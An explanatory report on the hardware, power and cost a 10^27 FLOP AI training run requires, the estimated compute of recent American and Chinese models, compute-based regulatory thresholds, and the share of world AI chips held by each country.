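# AI training compute outside the United States and the prospects of a 10^27 FLOP training run

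## What does a training run of 10^27 FLOP require?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence model. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of billions or trillions of numbers called parameters, and training is the calculation that sets their values. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. A run of 10^27 FLOP (a one followed by 27 zeros) would be about twice the size of the largest run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI.

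A 10^27 FLOP training run requires about 290,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, or somewhat over 100,000 of them for nine months. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Developers in China, Europe, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states have much less, so whether any of them could complete such a run depends first on these hardware requirements.

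### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next piece of a huge quantity of text and other data, and software slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct piece more likely. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

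Training compute covers both pretraining and the later stages of training. It excludes the experiments before a run and customers' use of the finished model. People often quote 10^27 for pretraining alone, which is a harder target. The cost of the later stages was becoming comparable with that of pretraining by late 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A developer that split its compute evenly between pretraining and the later stages would reach 10^27 FLOP in total with only 5 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining.

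Reinforcement learning also tends to use chips less efficiently. The model generates its attempts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Vladimir Nesov explains in *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* that for big models, generation speed depends on how fast a chip can read its high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor. Meanwhile, much of the chip's capacity for arithmetic goes unused.

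### Two ways of calculating the total

Someone who knows the hardware can calculate training compute from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it can perform each second under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a range of 20% to 60% for language models. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data from memory or for the result of an earlier step.

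Someone who knows the model can use a different formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of FLOP needed per active parameter to train on one token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the parameters into groups and sends each token through a few of them. The formula ignores the work of relating distant parts of a long text to one another, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%.

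By the formula, a 10^27 FLOP training run for a model with one trillion active parameters would need about 170 trillion tokens of data. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had processed dozens of trillions of tokens. With 50 trillion tokens, the model would need about 3.3 trillion active parameters. A developer short of data can train on the same text more than once, and Nesov considers up to four or five repetitions plausible.

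When both kinds of information are available, the two formulas typically agree within a factor of two. Developers seldom publish either. Parameter counts and data sizes are trade secrets, but outsiders can often learn something about data centres and chip purchases, so comparisons between countries rely on the hardware formula.

### Number formats and H100-equivalents

A FLOP count treats operations on long and short numbers alike. Training software can hold each number in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and chips process the shorter format faster. The H100 peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit, so at equal utilisation an 8-bit run needs about half as many chips to reach the same total in the same time. However, lower precision can make training unstable, because small rounding errors can spoil a long calculation. Erben and colleagues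 describe 16-bit as the industry standard, at least publicly, and 8-bit as promising.

Newer chips make the ambiguity worse. Nesov notes in a comment on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit could therefore take more than four times as much chip time as one in 8-bit on the same Rubin chips.

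To add up different kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak arithmetic performance. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in an interview with Transformer that an H100 is about three times as good as its predecessor, the A100. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 therefore come to roughly 8,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion also depends on the number format, since a Rubin chip counts for 2.2 times as many H100s in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The unit leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which is a real limitation when converting Huawei's Ascend chips rather than Nvidia's.

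### Chips, power and money

An H100 running 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the middle of the usual range, delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^27 FLOP therefore requires 2.5 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 79,000 years on a single chip. Finishing in 100 days takes roughly 290,000 H100-equivalents, and finishing in 180 days takes about 160,000.

Lower utilisation raises the number of chips needed. At 30%, the run needs about 386,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days or 214,000 for 180. That is a reasonable assumption. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1, and if the run lasted 90 days, its average utilisation was about 30%, including stoppages.

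The power and cost figures in the table are scaled down from Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion, or about 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent. This assumes that a smaller site would have the same power capacity and capital costs per H100-equivalent.

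| Length of run | Utilisation | H100-equivalents | Power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 40% | 290,000 | 0.46 GW | $14.5 billion |
| 100 days | 30% | 386,000 | 0.61 GW | $19 billion |
| 180 days | 40% | 161,000 | 0.25 GW | $8 billion |
| 180 days | 30% | 214,000 | 0.34 GW | $11 billion |
| 270 days | 40% | 107,000 | 0.17 GW | $5.4 billion |
| 270 days | 30% | 143,000 | 0.22 GW | $7.1 billion |

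You's figure for a 10^27 FLOP run is at least 200,000 chips and probably more, which is well within this range. All the chips at New Carlisle, running at 40% utilisation, could complete the run in about six weeks.

The run itself costs much less than buying the machines, which are used for other work afterwards. At 40% utilisation it takes about 690 million H100-hours, which at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, before staff, experiments and failed attempts. Electricity is a small part of this cost. A 100-day run at the same utilisation uses about 1.1 terawatt-hours, which comes to less than $80 million at an assumed seven cents per kilowatt-hour.

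A developer needs more chips than the run occupies, because it also has to serve customers and test new methods. You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 run would have tied up about half of them for three months. You called that "pretty irresponsible" because of those other needs. A developer that would commit no more than half its chips needs nearly 600,000 H100-equivalents to finish the run in 100 days at 40% utilisation, or fewer if it accepts a longer run.

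### How long a run can last

Most large runs take two to four months. Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest run that makes economic sense is 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The argument comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which considers a developer that wants the best possible result by a fixed deadline. Starting earlier gives the chips more days to compute, but starting later gives the developer better chips for the same money and better algorithms, which get more capability out of each FLOP. Because the developer largely commits to its hardware and training method at the start, a run that begins too early produces a worse result by the deadline than one that begins later with better chips and algorithms.

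Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g per year. A run that starts at time S and ends at time T, both measured in years, achieves a result proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S). Starting a day later improves the chips and algorithms by a fraction g/365 and shortens the run by a fraction 1/(365 × (T − S)). The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/g years.

The optimal run length then depends on g. With hardware progress alone, at the rate Sevilla and colleagues used, it is about 3.6 years. Adding their estimate of algorithmic progress cuts it to 1.2 years. If budgets are also rising, so that a developer who waits has more to spend, it drops to 6.5 months. In a case they added in May 2026, the developer can install new chips partway through the run, and the optimum rises to 10.2 months.

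Epoch AI based its nine-month figure on newer inputs, with algorithms improving threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improving 1.35-fold a year. As continuous annual rates, these are 1.10 and 0.30, which sum to 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months. Epoch AI also found that training times at the frontier had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

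This limit is an upper bound and a poor guide to how long developers will choose to train. In the LessWrong discussion *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a commenter from Epoch defended the reasoning as giving a compelling upper bound but added that other considerations also shape the decision. They put recent large runs at up to 90 days, well short of the limit. Faster algorithmic progress would lower the bound. If progress were sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the same calculation would give less than six months.

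The limit would loosen only a little for a developer that cannot buy better chips, for instance because of export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. With no hardware progress and algorithms still improving threefold a year, the optimal run lasts about 11 months. Developers that rent chips have an incentive to make runs shorter. If a run needs only a small part of what the cloud provider has available, Sevilla and colleagues expect the renter to wait and then use many more chips for a short time.

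Hardware failures are a lesser obstacle. Erben and colleagues report that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 30 minutes. At that rate, a cluster of 290,000 would have one about every ten minutes. But failures every three hours during Llama 3's training reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

For a developer that wants a competitive model, nine months is a reasonable outer limit for the run, which would require a cluster of at least 107,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. A longer run is physically possible. A government that wanted the milestone for its own sake could train for a full year with about 79,000 H100-equivalents at the same utilisation, though competitors might overtake the model before it was finished.

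### Why 10^27 serves as a marker

Interest in the 10^27 FLOP figure comes partly from laws that use training compute as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Legislators have adopted this proxy partly because developers can estimate training compute before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

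California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes integer and floating-point operations, as well as those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the law requires safety frameworks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A 10^27 run is ten times California's threshold and a hundred times the EU's.

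Such laws have to define what counts toward the total, and some of those choices affect developers with few chips. The clearest case is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Erben and colleagues would count the computing that the stronger model does during the new model's training, but not the computing used to train the stronger model itself. A developer could therefore get some benefit from another company's 10^27 FLOP run while its own official total stayed far lower.

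The thresholds may change. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. The company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

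Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of the 10^27 marker. Some developer may already have passed 10^27 without announcing it. Nesov guessed, before Anthropic's disclosure, that the company's Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

10^27 FLOP is a round number, and no known ability or danger appears abruptly when a training run crosses it. A run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP would need a tenth fewer chips and, with the same methods and data, would probably produce a model that users could hardly distinguish from one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

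## How large have the biggest training runs been?

Grok 4 had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The highest estimate for a Chinese model is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fourteenth as much, for GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu (now also called Z.ai). No developer is known to have announced a run of 10^27 FLOP, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have come close to or reached that size. Nearly all of these figures are outsiders' estimates, and in December 2026 Anthropic said that outsiders had been overestimating the size of its runs.

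### American runs up to 2025

Epoch AI searched new releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular downloads for models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. By mid-2025 it had found 33, of which 26 were American, four Chinese, two French and one Saudi. The earliest is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For almost two years after that, no new model had an estimate more than two and a half times as high. The estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is 5.0 × 10^25, and those for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are both 3.8 × 10^25.

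xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, released Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists it as the first model in Epoch's database above 10^26 FLOP. Its estimated training compute, 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, is about nine times the largest earlier estimate. This estimate is one of the firmer ones because xAI and Musk had talked openly about their hardware.

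The Grok 4 figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is less certain. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. At 40% utilisation, those hours would give only 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would require about 56% utilisation, which is near the top of the usual range. Grok 4 may therefore have used no more compute than Grok 3, in which case Grok 3 would hold the record at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

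OpenAI instead moved to a smaller training run in 2025. By a rough estimate, GPT-4.5, released in February, used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5, released six months later, used less. Epoch AI attributes the drop to better returns from post-training, meaning reinforcement learning and the other stages after pretraining. OpenAI could not quickly expand those stages to the scale of GPT-4.5, and doing so on top of an equally large pretraining run would have taken too much time and too much of the compute it needed for experiments. Chips were also in short supply, and the publication Transformer describes the companies as having run out of them.

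OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, even though its largest training run shrank.

### The runs of 2026

OpenAI's data suggest a return to heavier pretraining in 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the log-perplexity scores of the company's models, which measure how badly a model predicts the next token. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the scores as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, then a steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onward.

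Pachocki attributes the improvement mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. That is consistent with larger runs, but better data and algorithms also lower the score, so nobody can infer a FLOP total from the chart.

Hardware gives a more direct estimate. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips at its Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). If these were chips of Nvidia's GB200 generation, the kind planned for Abilene, each counts for about 2.5 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The cluster then comes to 250,000 H100-equivalents, which gives the following range:

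- 90 days at 30% utilisation: 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP
- 120 days at 40% utilisation: 1.04 × 10^27 FLOP

If OpenAI did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, the total could be up to twice as high. It would be lower if the 100,000 chips were not all used for this model throughout, or if much of the time went to reinforcement learning, which has poorer utilisation. The estimate also relies on a single news report for the chips and dates. Astra probably used more compute than Grok 4 and may have passed 10^27 FLOP.

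OpenAI's next run could exceed 10^27 FLOP by a clear margin. Infobae also reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects it to use 400,000 chips, without giving a date. Using four times as many chips as Astra for the same number of days would yield between 2.3 × 10^27 and 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. But in August 2026 OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed the pace of scaling for safety reasons, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

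xAI has announced the largest models but has yet to release them. In November 2025 Musk said that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said that the company's Colossus II site was training seven models at once, including one of 6 trillion parameters and one of 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5. In early December the model was still missing, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, and Musk had suggested in November that it might need another two or three months. Part of the delay may come from software, since xAI spent six to eight months rewriting the programs it uses for training.

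These parameter counts imply less training compute than they seem to. Suppose the 10-trillion-parameter model is a mixture of experts with a tenth of its parameters active, and xAI trains it on 50 trillion tokens. The token formula gives 6 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^13), or 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than the estimate for Grok 3. A third of the parameters would have to be active to reach 10^27 FLOP in pretraining with the same data. Reinforcement learning could supply some of the remaining compute, but the parameter counts alone are no reason to credit xAI with a 10^27 FLOP run.

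Google and Meta are harder to judge. Epoch AI included Gemini 2.5 Pro in its list because of the model's performance and Google's hardware, but did not estimate its training compute. Google has enough chips of its own to have passed 10^27 FLOP without outsiders noticing. Epoch AI's last figure for Meta is a preliminary 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), lists Meta with OpenAI and SpaceX among the companies working on models of about 10 trillion parameters.

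No training run is publicly known to have passed 10^27 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has asked forecasters whether any run will do so before June 2027, would accept a developer's own statement or, failing that, an estimate from Epoch AI. Neither is known to exist for a run of this size. This is weak evidence that no such run has happened, because American developers have mostly stopped publishing the numbers that would reveal one. Estimates of Astra's training compute range up to 10^27 FLOP and several larger projects are under way, so there is perhaps an even chance that some American developer had finished a 10^27 FLOP run by December 2026.

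### Anthropic's disclosure

McCandlish and Kaplan both disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Many took far less, according to Kaplan's article, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

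There is good reason to believe the statement. McCandlish conceded that publishing the information would help competitors. He also used it to argue for a lower regulatory threshold, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

The word "most" leaves room for a few much larger runs. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. If 5% of them are active and the model was trained on 50 trillion tokens, pretraining alone would take 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. scaling01 also thinks that Claude Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, several smaller runs could depend on one large run, and a count of models would not show this. Nesov's guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5 is compatible with the wording, but that run would have to be at least 13 times as large as the runs for most of that year's Claude models.

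The disclosure weakens the case for inferring the size of a training run from a company's spending. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost a tenth as much as one of 10^27, or $140 million to $210 million, which is around 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other models, so an outsider who assumed that a fixed large share went into one final run would greatly overestimate its size.

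When a developer publishes neither hardware nor data, Epoch AI makes a rough estimate of training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then reads off the compute that would match the new model's scores. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error in the published test was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

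The curve treats efficient training as extra compute. According to IT之家's report on Kaplan's article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's score on the same index rose from 127 to 149 with hardly any change in loss. An analyst who had only the scores could have wrongly inferred larger pretraining runs. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, for which it expects the relationship to differ.

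Estimates of training compute can span a wide range even when the developer has hinted at the cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10^25. Epoch had less information about Claude Opus 4 and labelled its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP speculative.

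The xAI estimates are less affected by these problems because they are based on hardware. Forecasts that assumed steady growth in the size of every developer's runs look less accurate. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. If most of Anthropic's 2026 releases stayed below 10^26 FLOP, the conservative figure now looks closer to the actual number.

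### Chinese runs

DeepSeek is the easiest Chinese developer to check, because it has published nearly everything that the calculation needs. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The token formula gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek also reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The two figures agree if utilisation was about 34% of the 16-bit peak, which is in the normal range. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, however, so it used a smaller share of the chips' capacity than 34%.

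DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on top of V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's total training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which leaves about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning and anything else the formula omits. A 10^27 FLOP run would be 250 times as large as R1's total.

The four Chinese models in Epoch AI's list of mid-2025 are all larger than R1 in training compute:

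- Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25
- ByteDance's Doubao-pro: 2.5 × 10^25
- Zhipu's GLM-4: 1.2 × 10^25
- Huawei's Pangu Ultra: 1.1 × 10^25

Epoch AI calculated the last three from parameters and data and rates them as high-precision. The highest estimate, for GLM-4-Plus, is the least certain. Zhipu did not publish the details needed to calculate it directly, so this low-precision figure presumably comes from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested that method, its estimates for all three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V2, Qwen-2 and Qwen-2.5 72B) were too high. GLM-4-Plus's training compute is therefore more likely to be below 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP than above it, and Doubao-pro may have been the largest Chinese training run of that period.

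The table applies the token formula to one large model from each of the other developers, and to newer models from Zhipu and Moonshot. It covers pretraining only and uses parameter and token counts that the developers have announced, with assumptions for three models. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the range assumes that between 3.2% (as in the earlier Kimi K2) and 5.5% (as in DeepSeek-V3) of the parameters are active. Baidu has said that less than 3% are active in ERNIE 5.0, and the table uses 3%. The table also assumes that ERNIE 5.0 and Kimi K3 were each trained on 15 trillion to 50 trillion tokens.

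| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | 389 billion | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Huawei Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 135 billion | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
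| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Over 1 trillion | Assumed | 36 trillion | About 7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Baidu ERNIE 5.0 | November 2025 | 2.4 trillion | Under 3% | Assumed | About 6 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Assumed | Assumed | About 8 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 |

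Total parameter count can be a misleading guide to training compute. Pangu Ultra, which Huawei trained on its own Ascend chips, has the fewest total parameters of any model in the table, but all of them are active, so training it took more than three times as much compute as training Kimi K2.

Kimi K3 is the Chinese model most likely to have set a new record in 2026. When Moonshot announced it, scaling01 called it by far the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4. To reach 10^26 FLOP in pretraining on 50 trillion tokens, it would need about 330 billion active parameters, or 12% of its total, which is more than double DeepSeek-V3's share. Even if Moonshot used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the highest estimate would rise only to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A total above 10^26 is possible but would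 require an unusual design or far more data.

K3 is already comparable with many American models in total parameters. scaling01 cites a remark by Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, that Claude Opus and GPT models are similar in size to Cursor's 1.5-trillion-parameter model. scaling01 also reports estimates of about 3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If those guesses are right, any American lead in training compute over K3 must come from more active parameters, more tokens or more reinforcement learning.

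How far Chinese developers trail depends on which American run they are compared with. Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 14 times that of GLM-4-Plus. A Claude model just under 10^26 FLOP would be less than three times GLM-4-Plus and twice the top of K3's pretraining range. *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that the gap in training compute between the two countries has grown, but not dramatically, and notes that the largest runs do not always produce the best models. It describes Grok 3 and Grok 4 as probably inefficient for their size and says Doubao-pro may be too. The xAI and OpenAI figures are still the relevant ones for judging who can complete a 10^27 FLOP run, because they show the scale American developers have reached.

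### Tsinghua's role

Tsinghua University in Beijing often comes up in discussions of Chinese AI, mostly because of companies that its researchers and graduates founded. Its best-known academic training run produced GLM-130B in 2022. The model has 130 billion parameters, all active, and its developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens with 768 A100 chips over two months. The formula gives 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a three-thousandth of 10^27. The university relied on Zhipu, a company that came out of a Tsinghua research group in 2019, to sponsor the computing.

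Zhipu's later runs are commercial. GLM-4, trained less than two years after GLM-130B, took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 40 times as much compute. Moonshot is more loosely connected to Tsinghua. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, studied there, but Moonshot is a private company with its own investors, and it developed Kimi K2 and K3. No run by the university itself is known to have reached 10^24 FLOP, so if a group with Tsinghua roots ever completes a 10^27 FLOP run, it will almost certainly be a company.

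### When each country passed each threshold

The dates below are those of public release or announcement. Training ended earlier, often by months.

| Training compute | First US model | First Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | Alibaba's Qwen-72B, November 2023 | 19 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | OpenAI's GPT-4, March 2023 | Zhipu's GLM-4, January 2024 | 10 months |
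| 10^26 FLOP | xAI's Grok 3, February 2025 | Not known to have been passed | At least 22 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | Not confirmed | Not known to have been passed | |

The American entries are fairly certain up to 10^26. Google trained PaLM's 540 billion parameters on 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 is estimated at twice the 10^25 threshold, and Grok 3 at nearly five times the 10^26 threshold. The Chinese entries are less certain. Qwen-72B was trained on 3 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but Baidu may have crossed 10^24 a month earlier with ERNIE 4.0, whose size it did not disclose. The estimate for GLM-4 is only 20% above 10^25. If it is slightly too high, the first Chinese model to cross that threshold was Doubao-pro or GLM-4-Plus, later in 2024, and the lag behind the United States grows to more than a year.

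The lag at 10^26 FLOP is already longer than at either lower threshold, unless a Chinese developer has passed that threshold without disclosing it. ByteDance is the most likely to have done so. It was the only Chinese company on Epoch AI's list of developers with enough hardware for large-scale training, and it publishes less about its main Doubao models than DeepSeek or Moonshot do about theirs.

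## How much computing power and money does each country have?

About 72% of the AI computing power that chipmakers have supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes chips it makes itself. Other countries have the remaining 18% or so.

The American share was between 60% and 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that cites Epoch AI's yearly figures.

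### Where the chips ended up

Epoch AI combines customs records with estimates of China's own chip production. Customs records are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China received about 18% of the chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power. The average chip that went to China therefore had little more than half the performance of the average chip worldwide.

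AI chips are hard to count from trade data. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that most international trade data use six-digit product codes, which mix AI equipment with other goods. Even under the specific US code for graphics processors, recorded imports are far below what Nvidia's production would imply, probably because many of the chips arrive inside servers. Anyone counting chips therefore has to infer how many are in each shipment of servers.

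The records of two trading partners can also disagree. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who relied on Malaysia's records would count most of those servers as still in Malaysia.

Customs records show where chips went but not who uses them, which is the largest gap in the data. Chinese companies rent many chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, expected these rentals to supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates about a fifth. If the chips inside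 China are 10% of the world's computing power and make up 76% to 80% of what Chinese companies use, those companies use about 13% of the world's total. That would narrow the American lead from about seven times China's computing power to between five and six times.

The same problem affects the 18% that belongs to neither country. It includes Malaysian and Singaporean data centres with Chinese tenants and sites that American cloud companies run abroad. An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), added up individual machines instead of shipments. It gave the United States about 75% of total performance, China 15% and everyone else 10%, with only marginal roles for Britain, Germany and Japan. Other countries account for even less of the training. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* added up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database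 and found that American and Chinese models account for nearly all of it, so most chips in the rest of the world must be used for something other than training large local models.

A country with a small share of the world's AI chips could still have enough for a 10^27 FLOP run. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Finishing the run in nine months would take a cluster of at least about 107,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.5% of that total. Many countries may have that many chips in total, but few have a single developer that controls that many.

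### China's total stock

Estimates of China's total computing power have risen quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million. By autumn, the Institute for Progress had estimated 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The ChinaTalk and Institute for Progress estimates include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which accounts for part of the increase.

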